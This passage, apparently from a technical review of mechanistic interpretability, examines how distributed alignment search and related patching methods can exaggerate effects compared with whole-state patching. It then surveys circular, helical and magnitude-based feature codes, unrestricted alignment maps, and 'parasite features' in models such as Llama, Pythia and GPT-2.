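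Copying one direction often has a larger effect than copying the whole state, but not always. Suppose one pair has *Δ* = *g* = (1, 0) and another has *Δ* = *g* = (0, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but copying any one direction has a mean effect of only ½, because its effects on the two pairs always sum to 1.

### The loss decides where in the range a direction ends up

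The cross-entropy loss that DAS usually minimises reaches zero only when the patched model is certain of the source answer, and the source run is rarely certain. If the source run gives "terrible" a probability of 0.8, a patch that reproduces this probability exactly has a loss of 0.22, while a patch that raises it to 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours directions that raise the probability above the source run's. Tigges and colleagues instead used the logit difference as the loss, and it has no limit.

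A loss can instead aim at a target. Tanyel and Ayvaz define the *total effect* *T* as the change in the logit difference when the whole base input is replaced by the source input, and they train DAS to minimise

(effect of the patch − *T*)²,

averaged over pairs. Overshooting *T* now costs as much as falling short of it by the same amount.

Hitting the target still doesn't identify the right direction. In the two-coordinate example, patching along *Δ*, the direction in which the inputs differ, gives exactly the target of 1. Patching along *g*, the direction to which the output responds, also gives 1, because the unit vector (0.71, 0.71) has a dot product of 1.41 with *g* and 0.71 with *Δ*, and these multiply to 1. Both directions have zero squared error, so the error can't be used to choose between them.

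CDAS, a variant of DAS that Bao and colleagues introduced in 2026, aims at a richer target. They argue that maximising the probability of a desired answer makes steering prone to overfitting. CDAS keeps the subspace swap but trains it to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the patched distribution *p* and the source distribution *q*:

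½ KL(*p* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*q* ‖ *m*), with *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so a patch that is more confident than the source run pays for it. The target also covers words other than the two answers. A patch that makes "terrible" more likely than "great" but disturbs the rest of the vocabulary does not fully match it.

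### The final state, where the right answer is known

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested these losses on 90 tasks, including all of CausalGym, tasks from RAVEL, the name task from GPT-2 and several sentiment templates. They used 14 models from six families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For each task and model, they trained single directions at the final state before the model computes its logits. Copying the whole state there has an effect of exactly *T*, so any larger effect is an excess.

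With cross-entropy, the effect of DAS exceeded *T* in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations of task and model analysed. The median effect was between 1.64*T* and 3.00*T*, depending on the model. Changing only the loss to squared error, with the same starting directions, removed most of this excess and typically brought the effect within 3% of *T*. With CDAS, the median effect was 0.91*T* to 1.06*T*, though individual cases ranged from −0.15*T* to 1.95*T*.

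The geometry also predicted the size of the effect. In tasks with two fixed answers, the median angle between the average change of the state and the direction to which the output responds was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula above gives a maximum effect of about 3.3*T*. For 13 of the models, the predicted maximum was typically within 2–6% of the largest effect found by searching. The prediction was less accurate for Gemma-2-9B because it compresses its logits with a nonlinear function.

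The exceptions support the explanation too. In 28 cases some direction could exceed *T* but cross-entropy DAS didn't, and 27 of these involved one kind of sentence in which the base answer was always "ever". The models already gave "ever" a probability below 1%. Lowering it further greatly increases the log odds but hardly changes the probability of the source answer, so it barely reduces the cross-entropy loss. In the name task with 20 different names, no single direction reached *T* in any model, as in the example with two pairs that need different directions. With 16 or more dimensions, DAS exceeded *T* on this task too.

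Testing on unfamiliar sentences removed much of the excess. Cross-entropy DAS had a median effect of only 0.45*T* on Kumon and Yanaka's test set, which has new words and a new template. Directions trained on the film template had a median effect of 0.83*T* on other sentiment templates. But in 97 cases from the first test, a direction found in training could still exceed *T*, and DAS exceeded it in 90 of them. A demanding test set is therefore useful but doesn't replace a comparison with the whole state.

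### Inside the network

Copying the whole state at a single word in an earlier layer doesn't necessarily have an effect of *T*, so a direction's effect there should be compared with the measured effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison for cross-entropy DAS at 18,221 places in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of them (90%), with a median excess of 0.14*T*.

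One example pairs the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" with a negative version in Qwen2.5-0.5B. At "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole state had an effect of 0.09*T*, while patching the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86*T*. A map of DAS scores would mark this position as important for sentiment, although very little of the difference between the reviews passes through it at that layer.

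Much of this excess depends on attention. An attention head gives each earlier word a score and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If a word has a weight of 1%, its score has to rise by about 4.6 for the weight to reach 50%. Copying the whole state raises the score only by as much as the two inputs differ in what the head responds to. A learned direction can mix that difference with whatever raises the score most, as the halfway vector mixes *Δ* with *g*. The last word then attends to a position it would normally ignore.

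To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed all later attention weights at their base-run values. The DAS effect at "cherished" fell from 0.86*T* to 0.09*T*. Across all places, this removed 58% of the DAS excess but only 10% of the effect of copying whole states.

DAS also had an effect at 4,300 places where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04*T*, but even a small effect is a problem for anyone using DAS to trace a path through the network, because it suggests a step that the network doesn't take on these inputs.

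CDAS and the squared error with target *T* did not solve this problem. Among 4,630 places where copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, cross-entropy DAS produced a spurious effect at 4,300, the squared error at 4,354 and CDAS at 3,720. Both alternatives use the output of the complete source run as their target. A single place may contribute little or nothing to that output, and a patch there can get closer to the target by creating an effect of its own. Most of the excess disappeared when the target for the squared error was instead the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. These tests cover swaps between inputs, so they don't show how well CDAS works for steering, its main purpose.

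Patching along a direction can change the output more than copying the whole state, even when the direction wasn't found by training. Outside the name task, patching along the difference of means had 0.88 times the total effect of copying whole states, and patching along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Patching along the vector halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. In training, the loss leads the search to such vectors.

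### Published scores reconsidered

CausalGym reported scores for whole-state patching, so comparing it with the other methods requires no new experiments. At each of nine model sizes, the median ratio of DAS's score to that of whole-state patching was between 2.1 and 3.1. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740 comparisons. Arora and colleagues had already suspected that access to the model's outputs explained much of DAS's advantage. The comparison supports this, because DAS was the only method trained on the effect of its own intervention and the only one that regularly outscored whole-state patching.

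Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's released code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which matters when the sentences have different numbers of tokens before the patch. The bug affects 19 of the 29 tasks. They reran these tasks on five small models with the positions corrected, and the median score of the difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%. Linear probes reached 96–100%, and DAS still scored well above the whole state.

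The correction changes how to read the grammatical results. In the gender task, the difference of means had seemed to capture only 25% of the whole-state effect, but about two thirds of the pairs have mismatched positions, so the low score may come largely from the bug rather than a poor direction. Number agreement has far fewer mismatches, and the tasks with "any", "ever" and filler-gap questions have none.

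Copying whole states also confirms the path that Arora and colleagues traced for negation in Pythia-1b, giving the same sequence of words. In layers 6 to 8, however, DAS still has an effect of 1.1*T* to 1.4*T* at "No", where copying the whole state has an effect of at most 0.06*T*. The information has already moved to later words by then, and holding attention fixed removes at least 97% of the DAS effect.

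The sentiment score that motivated the analysis is weaker evidence of an excess than the other results. It depends on only 22 to 28 test prompts per model and on choosing the best layer. Three new training runs in Pythia-1.4b averaged 114.7%, but the 95% range was 85% to 137%, which includes 100%. Across seven models, the averages ran from 79% to 199%, and no 95% range was entirely above 100%. The code also trained the direction by patching only the adjective, so training did not directly optimize the score for patching all positions. The published 109.8% may be partly due to chance, but the excess in the larger experiments is not.

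### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report three things with every learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Because a feature may need two places at once, also measure how much the place adds when it is patched together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and use the larger figure.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training loss and don't count it as extra evidence about the place.
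3. If the reference is not reliably above zero but the learned effect is, don't conclude that the network uses the place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and needs no gradients. For the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it gives these results:

| Place | Whole-state reference | DAS effect | Ratio | DAS effect lost with attention fixed |
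|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50*T* | 0.31*T* | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54*T* | 0.53*T* | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10*T* | 0.86*T* | 8.5 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05*T* | – | 88% |
| Final state | 1.00*T* | 2.98*T* | 2.98 | 0% |

"Sweet" in layer 8 seems more important than "cherished" in layer 10 by the reference, but less important by the DAS column alone. The excess is large at the final state, but it doesn't depend on attention there because the model computes its answer directly from that state.

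The check measures only the size of an effect, so a direction can pass it and still be wrong. For example, the illusory diagonal in the three-unit network of Makelov and colleagues would pass with a ratio of 1. Their residual-stream direction for name position has a larger effect than the whole state, but several other tests support it. A ratio above 1 is therefore a reason to discount the excess, but it isn't a reason to reject the direction.

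The reference can also be too low because it covers only the last token of each part of a sentence, and at most two parts at a time. It therefore misses any feature that the network uses only through three or more parts. The measurements inside the network come mostly from models with a billion parameters or fewer, none of them instruction-tuned.

### When a large effect can still be informative

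Patching one direction can also change the output more than patching the whole state because the source differs from the base in two ways that have opposite effects. Suppose the source is a negative review that also mentions a famous director, whose name makes "great" more likely. If copying the sentiment alone moves the logit difference by 3 towards "terrible" and copying the name moves it by 1 the other way, copying the whole state moves it by only 2. The sentiment direction then scores 150%, which is a valid result because the direction separates two features that the whole state combines.

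The remedy is to use pairs that differ only in the feature. Tanyel and Ayvaz built such pairs for number agreement, because CausalGym's pairs often change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". The excess hardly changed. At the final state, the median effect of DAS was 1.20*T* to 2.14*T* on the new pairs, compared with 1.17*T* to 2.09*T* on the original ones. A competing feature therefore doesn't explain the excess in these tasks, but it might in others.

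Copying the whole state is a suitable reference only when the patch is supposed to produce the source's answer. In RAVEL, a patch for a city's country should leave its language alone, but copying the whole state changes both. In some of the price-bracket pairs in Alpaca, the correct answer after the patch differs from the source's own answer. A good subspace should do better than the whole state in these cases, and doing so is evidence that it isolates the variable.

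An excess is also a real change in behaviour, which may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model. It is less clear whether it reveals anything about the model's normal computation. Wu and colleagues hold that such effects may reveal latent causal structure. Their view would be more convincing if some natural input made the network use the same route from state to output, but Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether any input does.

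## Days, digits and sequences: features that do not fit one direction

Sentiment and grammatical number each vary between two poles, so a single direction can represent them. The day of the week has seven values that repeat in a cycle, and a numerical feature can have a hundred values. The claim that a network represents such a feature linearly could mean that the feature has a single direction, or only that it has a linear subspace of several dimensions, in which its values may lie along a curve. Both readings could be false, because the feature might share all its directions with other features and have no linear subspace of its own.

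If a rank-one swap works for all of a feature's values, that is evidence that the feature is encoded along a single direction. If only a higher-rank swap works, the feature is encoded in a subspace with more than one dimension, but the swap doesn't show how the values are arranged inside it, because it replaces all the subspace's coordinates at once. If swaps fail at every rank, the search may have missed the right subspace. The evidence that the feature isn't encoded in a subspace is much stronger when some other intervention succeeds.

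### Moving a day round a circle

Suppose a network places the seven days at equal angles on a circle and later layers read the day from the angle. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on in steps of 51.4 degrees. With Monday as the base and Wednesday as the source, a rank-two swap replaces both coordinates and gives Wednesday's position. Swapping only the first coordinate gives (−0.22, 0), which is near the centre, at an angle halfway between Thursday's and Friday's. Swapping only the second gives (1, 0.97), whose angle is closest to Tuesday's.

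A slanted direction can work better for some pairs. Patching along the line from Monday to Wednesday, (−0.78, 0.62), turns Monday into Wednesday. The same direction also works between Sunday and Thursday and between Friday and Saturday, because those lines are parallel to it, but it works for no other pairs. Every direction has this limit, so a rank-one swap reproduces the source day exactly for at most six of the 42 ordered pairs. The rank-two swap does so for all 42.

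Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in language models. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions and plotted the part of the state that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, as did the days and months in Mistral 7B. They count a two-dimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts or two parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude could be independent, which would make them two features. The coordinates of a circle are dependent whichever way the axes point, because knowing one narrows the other to two values. Engels and colleagues still call the representation linear in the sense that it occupies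 a low-dimensional linear subspace.

The experiment used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to test whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly despite having the circles, so a model can form this representation without being able to calculate with it.

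Their patch works at the token that names the day. They take the five leading principal components of the states there, *W*, and fit a linear map *P* from these five numbers to the day's position on a circle. To change the day, they compute

*h*′ = *m* + *W*ᵀ*P*⁺(*c* − *PWm*),

where *m* is the average state over all prompts, *c* is the new day's ideal position, and *P*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *P*, which turns a position on the circle back into five numbers. Unlike an ordinary swap, this uses no source state, only the source's label, and it resets everything outside the circle to its average. In the early layers of both models, it had almost as much effect as copying the whole state. It usually also beat copying the five principal components from a source run, but that comparison is uneven, because copying the components left the rest of the base state in place to argue for the old day.

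The plane found by the autoencoder gave similar results without the fitted components. At layer 8 of Mistral, patching it put the new answer ahead by an average of 2.01 logits, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. The autoencoder's plane still gave 2.32 when used unchanged at layer 6, where the circle fitted at layer 8 had no effect. When Engels and colleagues moved the state to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

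### A ring or seven points?

A circle suggests a continuous quantity, and Engels and colleagues found some support for this. "Very early on Monday" moved Mistral's state slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that the model makes little use of the space between the days.

They fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven average states in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the state along it in equal steps. At layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day, then changed rapidly on the way to the next. At layer 28, the output changed more smoothly, but a change to the state that late in the model passes almost directly into the scores for the output words.

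Clock times shifted the state round the circle of days by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather shifted it about as much. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the state halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day there instead.

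In 32,799 excerpts of web text, states for the same weekday were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted the states for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, seven separate clusters remained. Their evidence from the model's sensitivity is weaker because the scores for weekday names account for much, but not all, of the step pattern.

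This is consistent with the patching results, because swaps between real prompts only put the state at one of the seven points. The swaps can show that the plane encodes the day of the week, but they would work equally well if the points formed a ring, an irregular polygon or a scatter.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a code with several circles at once. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and modelled the state at the first number *a* as

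*h* = *C* [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …]ᵀ,

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. *C* is a matrix that they fitted to the model's states. The straight component and the circles together form a generalised helix.

Circles are convenient for addition because angles add. With period 10, the number 37 is at 252 degrees and 25 is at 180. They add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 2. This gives the last digit of 62 but can't distinguish 62 from 52. With period 100, the angles are 133.2 and 90 degrees, and their sum, 223.2, belongs to 62 alone. That circle would be enough in principle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, and shorter periods place them farther apart.

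To test the helical code, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a base prompt with a different first number and replaced the state at that number with the helix's value for *a*. They then measured how much the score of the right answer for *a* rose. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for GPT-J. The principal components and the polynomial have as many terms as the helix.

| Task | Whole state | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
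|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of *a* ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, patching in the fitted helix had 86% of the effect of patching in the whole state, and removing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as removing the whole state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect, which shows that the formula can't fit just any arrangement of numbers. Because the patch inserts points that the formula predicts, it gives stronger evidence for a particular shape than a swap could. But the helix did worse than principal components on division, multiplication and the equation task, so it probably isn't everything the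 model stores about a number.

Llama-3.1-8B also uses the number code to answer calendar questions. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to show that the model finds "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not move six steps around the month circle, as the circles for days and months suggest it would.

Subspaces were trained at the last token for the month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the layer 18 MLP, swapping either input worked more than 95% of the time. After that MLP, the success rate for swapping the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer began to work. A probe detected no reliable circular representation of the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

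Patching between tasks then showed that the subspace contained the sum before the model converted it to a month. Copying the subspace from a month question into an ordinary sum made the model output a number such as 14 (or, oddly, 114) instead of a month. The expected number appeared in over 60% of cases. The patch also distinguished 3 from 15, although both mean March. When the month question was "twenty months after October", which the model gets wrong, patching often produced 30, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

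This is consistent with the earlier result that patching the circle changes the answer. The circle is at the token that names the month, where it can provide later layers with the month in the question, but the model does the addition elsewhere. The DAS subspaces for days and months had eight dimensions, the largest number that Feucht and colleagues tried for them, so the search doesn't establish how many dimensions the sum needs.

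### Sequences stored by size

Curved codes of this kind still have a linear subspace that a swap can replace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks whose individual features have no such subspace. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates a single state after each token. They trained a type called gated recurrent units to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 hidden units, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences without error.

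Csordás and colleagues tested whether each position in the sequence has its own subspace, using a version of DAS that learned both a rotation and which of the rotated coordinates belonged to each position. They ran the same test for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The first two rows of the table show how often these linear swaps produced the intended sequence.

| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
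|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per symbol | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair of symbols | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Change by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the smallest networks, the gates that admit new input closed gradually over the sequence, in step with one another, so later symbols entered the state at a smaller scale. Similarly, the decimal 3.14 holds three digits at a single point on the number line, and the scale of each digit's contribution shows its place. Swapping the value along that line replaces all three digits. To change only the middle digit from 1 to 7, one adds 0.1 × (7 − 1) and gets 3.74.

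The intervention that worked does the same with vectors. To replace the old symbol at position *j* with a new one, it computes

*h*′ = *h* + *s_j* ⊙ (*e*_new − *e*_old), with *s_j* = *gγ^j* + *βj* + *b*.

Each symbol has a learned vector *e*, and *s_j* scales each coordinate separately according to the position (⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication). The other letters are learned vectors too. The network can recover the sequence because it outputs the symbol with the largest contribution, receives that symbol as its next input, subtracts its contribution, and then finds the next largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. Probes designed to read the whole sequence from the state in one step failed, including nonlinear ones, while probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded.

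The magnitude intervention in the last row of the table also works in the largest networks, where each symbol has its own subspace, so its success alone doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence for magnitudes in the small networks comes from the gates, the probes and the failure of the linear swaps. A poor search probably doesn't explain that failure, because DAS succeeded in equally small networks that did not receive their own output as input. Nobody has shown that a large transformer stores anything this way, and the code suits only tasks that involve reading a list in order.

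### What happens when the alignment map can be any function

These networks give researchers a reason to go beyond rotations. Causal abstraction allows this, because its definition accepts any invertible function as the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for its task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

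- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs give different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the ability of an unrestricted function to act as a lookup table. Every input has its own state, so the function can assign that state any coordinates, for example one group for the algorithm's variable and another for the rest of the input. A swap then combines the variable's value from the source with the rest of the base input. Usually no input has this combination, so the inverse function can map it to any unused state, including one that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The network must still solve the task, because swapping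 an input with itself changes nothing and the answer must be right in that case too.

Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a function from limited data, but their experiments suggest that doing so is often easy. They used reversible neural networks as alignment maps and tested them on new examples. In the equality task, these nonlinear maps found the two relations almost perfectly in every layer, whereas rotations had done worse in the later layers. The nonlinear maps also exceeded 80% accuracy in an untrained version of the network.

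The results on language models are more striking. The task was again indirect object identification, with the order of the names as the variable. In Pythia models with random weights, the nonlinear maps reached 100% at every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. A random transformer presumably preserves the order of the names somewhere in its state, and the map can then work out the order and move the state to wherever the right name scores highest. Makelov and colleagues' random MLP also preserved the relevant information and had a state that could be moved to change the output.

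The largest of these models began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers was almost perfect before, during and after that point, so its score cannot be used to tell whether the model can do the task. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Rotations were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

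### Three ways to respond

The simplest response is to allow only rotations. This works well on the Pythia models, but it assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so researchers can't use it to discover that the hypothesis is false. With only rotations, they would have missed the code in the small recurrent networks. There is also no agreed limit on how complicated a map can be. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it.

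It may be better to restrict the map by deriving it from a specific hypothesis. For 64 hidden units, the magnitude intervention of Csordás and colleagues has 2,176 adjustable parameters, about as many as the 2,016 of a rotation. It can express position nonlinearly but is far less flexible than a reversible neural network. The fitted helix is similarly restricted, and the results with shuffled numbers show that this restriction limits what the helix can fit.

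Researchers can also require the map to work when the wording, the answer words or the task changes. Testing it on new examples of the same kind isn't enough, since the maps for untrained models passed that test. In the Alpaca experiments, subspaces learned in a random model failed every one of these harder transfers. A lookup table would also be unlikely to pass a transfer like Feucht and colleagues' patches between months and sums. However, a map can also fail to transfer because the network handles the two cases differently.

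*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for a third response, comparison with randomised networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social perception in a dead fish. The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights and using the result as the baseline to beat. Other comparisons randomise only some layers or use a checkpoint from early in training. By this standard, the rotation provides some evidence about the trained Pythia models, but the eight-layer map provides none.

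The paper calls this a low bar. A higher score in the trained network shows that training created something the map can use, though not necessarily the proposed algorithm.

### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show how far this problem extends even when the maps are not neural networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables.

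The network is so small that Méloux and colleagues could list every group of neurons and the ways of reading true or false from their activations. They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of these perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of all the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though not to one.

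Such counts probably overstate the problem for language models, because a task with many values and long inputs rules out more candidate accounts than the four combinations of two bits can. But they show that conflicting accounts of the same network can all score perfectly, and choosing the simplest account didn't single one out.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, work out which differences between descriptions are harmless. They divide a state's coordinates into blocks, one for each high-level variable. Any invertible change inside a block, followed by a reordering of coordinates, preserves every abstraction built on those blocks, provided that the pairing of blocks with variables is updated to match. Any other change breaks at least one of those abstractions. A swap therefore can't distinguish a ring of weekdays from seven scattered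 points, because bending the plane into a different shape doesn't change the result of replacing the whole plane.

Mixing blocks, by contrast, can break an abstraction. Suppose two bits *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have their own block, and the new coordinates are *y*₁ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₂. Setting *x*₁ to 0 now means copying the current value of *y*₂ into *y*₁, so the intervention no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value, and reading *x*₁ requires both coordinates. Some abstractions happen to survive such mixing. The theorem assumes the blocks are already right, so it can't help choose between the 159 placements.

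A more demanding score can reject some of them. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty scores on ten systems with known explanations, such as colliding particles that obey a gas law and a simulated computer chip. They also built wrong explanations for each system. In six further experiments, each designed around a specific error, interchange accuracy detected only two of the errors. It checks only the output, so it can miss an intermediate variable with the wrong value, and it doesn't disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.

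Their alternative, the *causal abstraction error*, intervenes on the detailed system, translates the results into the high-level model's variables, and averages their distance from that model's predictions. It also adds noise to the parts that are irrelevant under the explanation. It detected all six errors and usually needed about 30 interventions, although a mistake that affects only a small share of inputs takes proportionally more. Applying it to a language model would require a stated value for each intermediate variable and a clear claim about which parts of the state don't matter. Most DAS studies provide neither. The score also doesn't test the alignment map itself, so a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

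## The carry in addition: a subspace that steers the answer but is not needed for it

Unrestricted alignment maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network. Sutter and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* that a much simpler map can also mislead. Their main example is two-digit addition.

To add 27 and 64 on paper, one adds the units to get 11, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models do the same and store whether to carry as a yes/no variable. If the base is "The sum of 27 and 64 is" and the source is "The sum of 18 and 11 is", copying the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81, because the source doesn't need a carry. Copying the source's answer would give 29, which counts as a failure.

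Llama-3.1-8B suits this test because it solves over 99% of such problems. It also treats a two-digit number as one token, so it must determine the carry before it outputs anything. The table gives the percent accuracy of different patches in this model.

| What the patch copies | Average over layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 35 | 45 |
| Principal components | 37 | 56 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 38 | 55 |
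| Selected neurons | 47 | 58 |
| DAS subspace | 54 | 65 |
| DAS subspace, trained with a nonlinear function | 53 | 65 |

Half the pairs were random and the other half always required a new answer, so a patch that did nothing would be right about 25% of the time. The last row shows the simpler competition method that Arad and colleagues describe, which clearly beat DAS on facts about cities but brought no gain here. Mueller and colleagues concluded that the model may have no carry variable, or may store one nonlinearly.

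### Reading one direction and writing another

Sutter and colleagues followed the rotation with an invertible linear map on the first two of the new coordinates. They swapped only the first resulting coordinate and then undid both steps. They trained this combined map at the last token on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others. The swap changed the tens digit as intended across many layers, while rotations alone again failed to do so consistently.

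The new patch is still rank one, but its projector is oblique, so it reads along one vector, *w*, and writes along another, *u*. Both vectors lie in the same learned plane. Since *u* can be long, the patch can also amplify the difference it reads.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the map itself created the connection, rather than revealing that Llama reads and writes the carry along different directions. They call the result a *parasite feature*, which joins a *discriminative direction* to a *steering direction*. The model's states separate into two classes along the discriminative direction, and pushing them along the steering direction changes the output as desired, but the model doesn't use the first direction to control the second.

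### When a linear map can build the connection

Their theorem gives three conditions under which some invertible linear map makes a network match the algorithm:

- Along one direction, the states of the two classes lie on opposite sides of a gap.
- Along another direction, a large enough push one way produces one of the desired outputs, and a push the other way produces the other.
- The states within each class lie close enough together along the discriminative direction. A patch between classes can then cross the steering threshold while a patch within a class does not.

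The proof constructs the map. Let *p* be the discriminative direction and *q* the steering direction, both of length 1, and let *ρ* = *p* · *q*. The patch reads along *w* = *p* and writes along

*u* = (1 − *λρ*)*p* + *λq*,

where *λ* sets the strength of the push. At right angles, *ρ* is zero and *u* is simply *p* + *λq*.

Suppose states with a carry lie between 2.9 and 3.1 along *p*, and states without one lie between −3.1 and −2.9. All states lie between −0.2 and 0.2 along *q*. The answer rises by ten if a push takes the state above 5 along *q*, and falls by ten if it takes the state below −5. With *λ* = 2, copying from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 moves the state by about −6 along *p* and therefore about −12 along *q*, so the answer falls from 91 to 81. Two inputs that both need a carry differ by at most 0.2 along *p*, so a patch between them moves the state by at most 0.4 along *q* and the answer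 stays the same. The patch gives the expected answer for every pair, whether or not the model uses *p* to control *q*.

A rotation must read and write along the same unit vector, so it can't amplify anything. With the vector halfway between *p* and *q*, the movement along *q* is half the inputs' difference along *p* plus half their difference along *q*. In the example this is about 3, below the threshold. If the two classes were at −6 and 6 instead, the movement would be about 6 and the rotation would succeed. The theorem for rotations therefore requires a wider separation between the classes, as well as little variation within each class along both directions, so rotations are less prone to this problem but can still have it.

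Besides the three conditions, the proof assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs. It needs this assumption because it treats a patch within a class as correct if the answer doesn't change. Llama satisfies the assumption for addition.

### Making gender control the verb

To show how easily such connections arise, Sutter and colleagues invented a rule, absent from English, that the verb is singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one. "The man next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, so they couldn't require a perfect match with the algorithm. Instead, they measured how far a patch moved the odds between singular and plural verbs, and trained patches between subjects of the same gender to change nothing.

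The extended map worked well on new sentence pairs, and did so in other models too. In Qwen2-1.5B, its best layer scored 2.8 on CausalGym's log-odds scale, so the patch multiplied the odds of the target verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12. The GPT-2 Medium result matters most for ordinary DAS, because a single direction found by rotation had a large effect for a rule the model hasn't learned.

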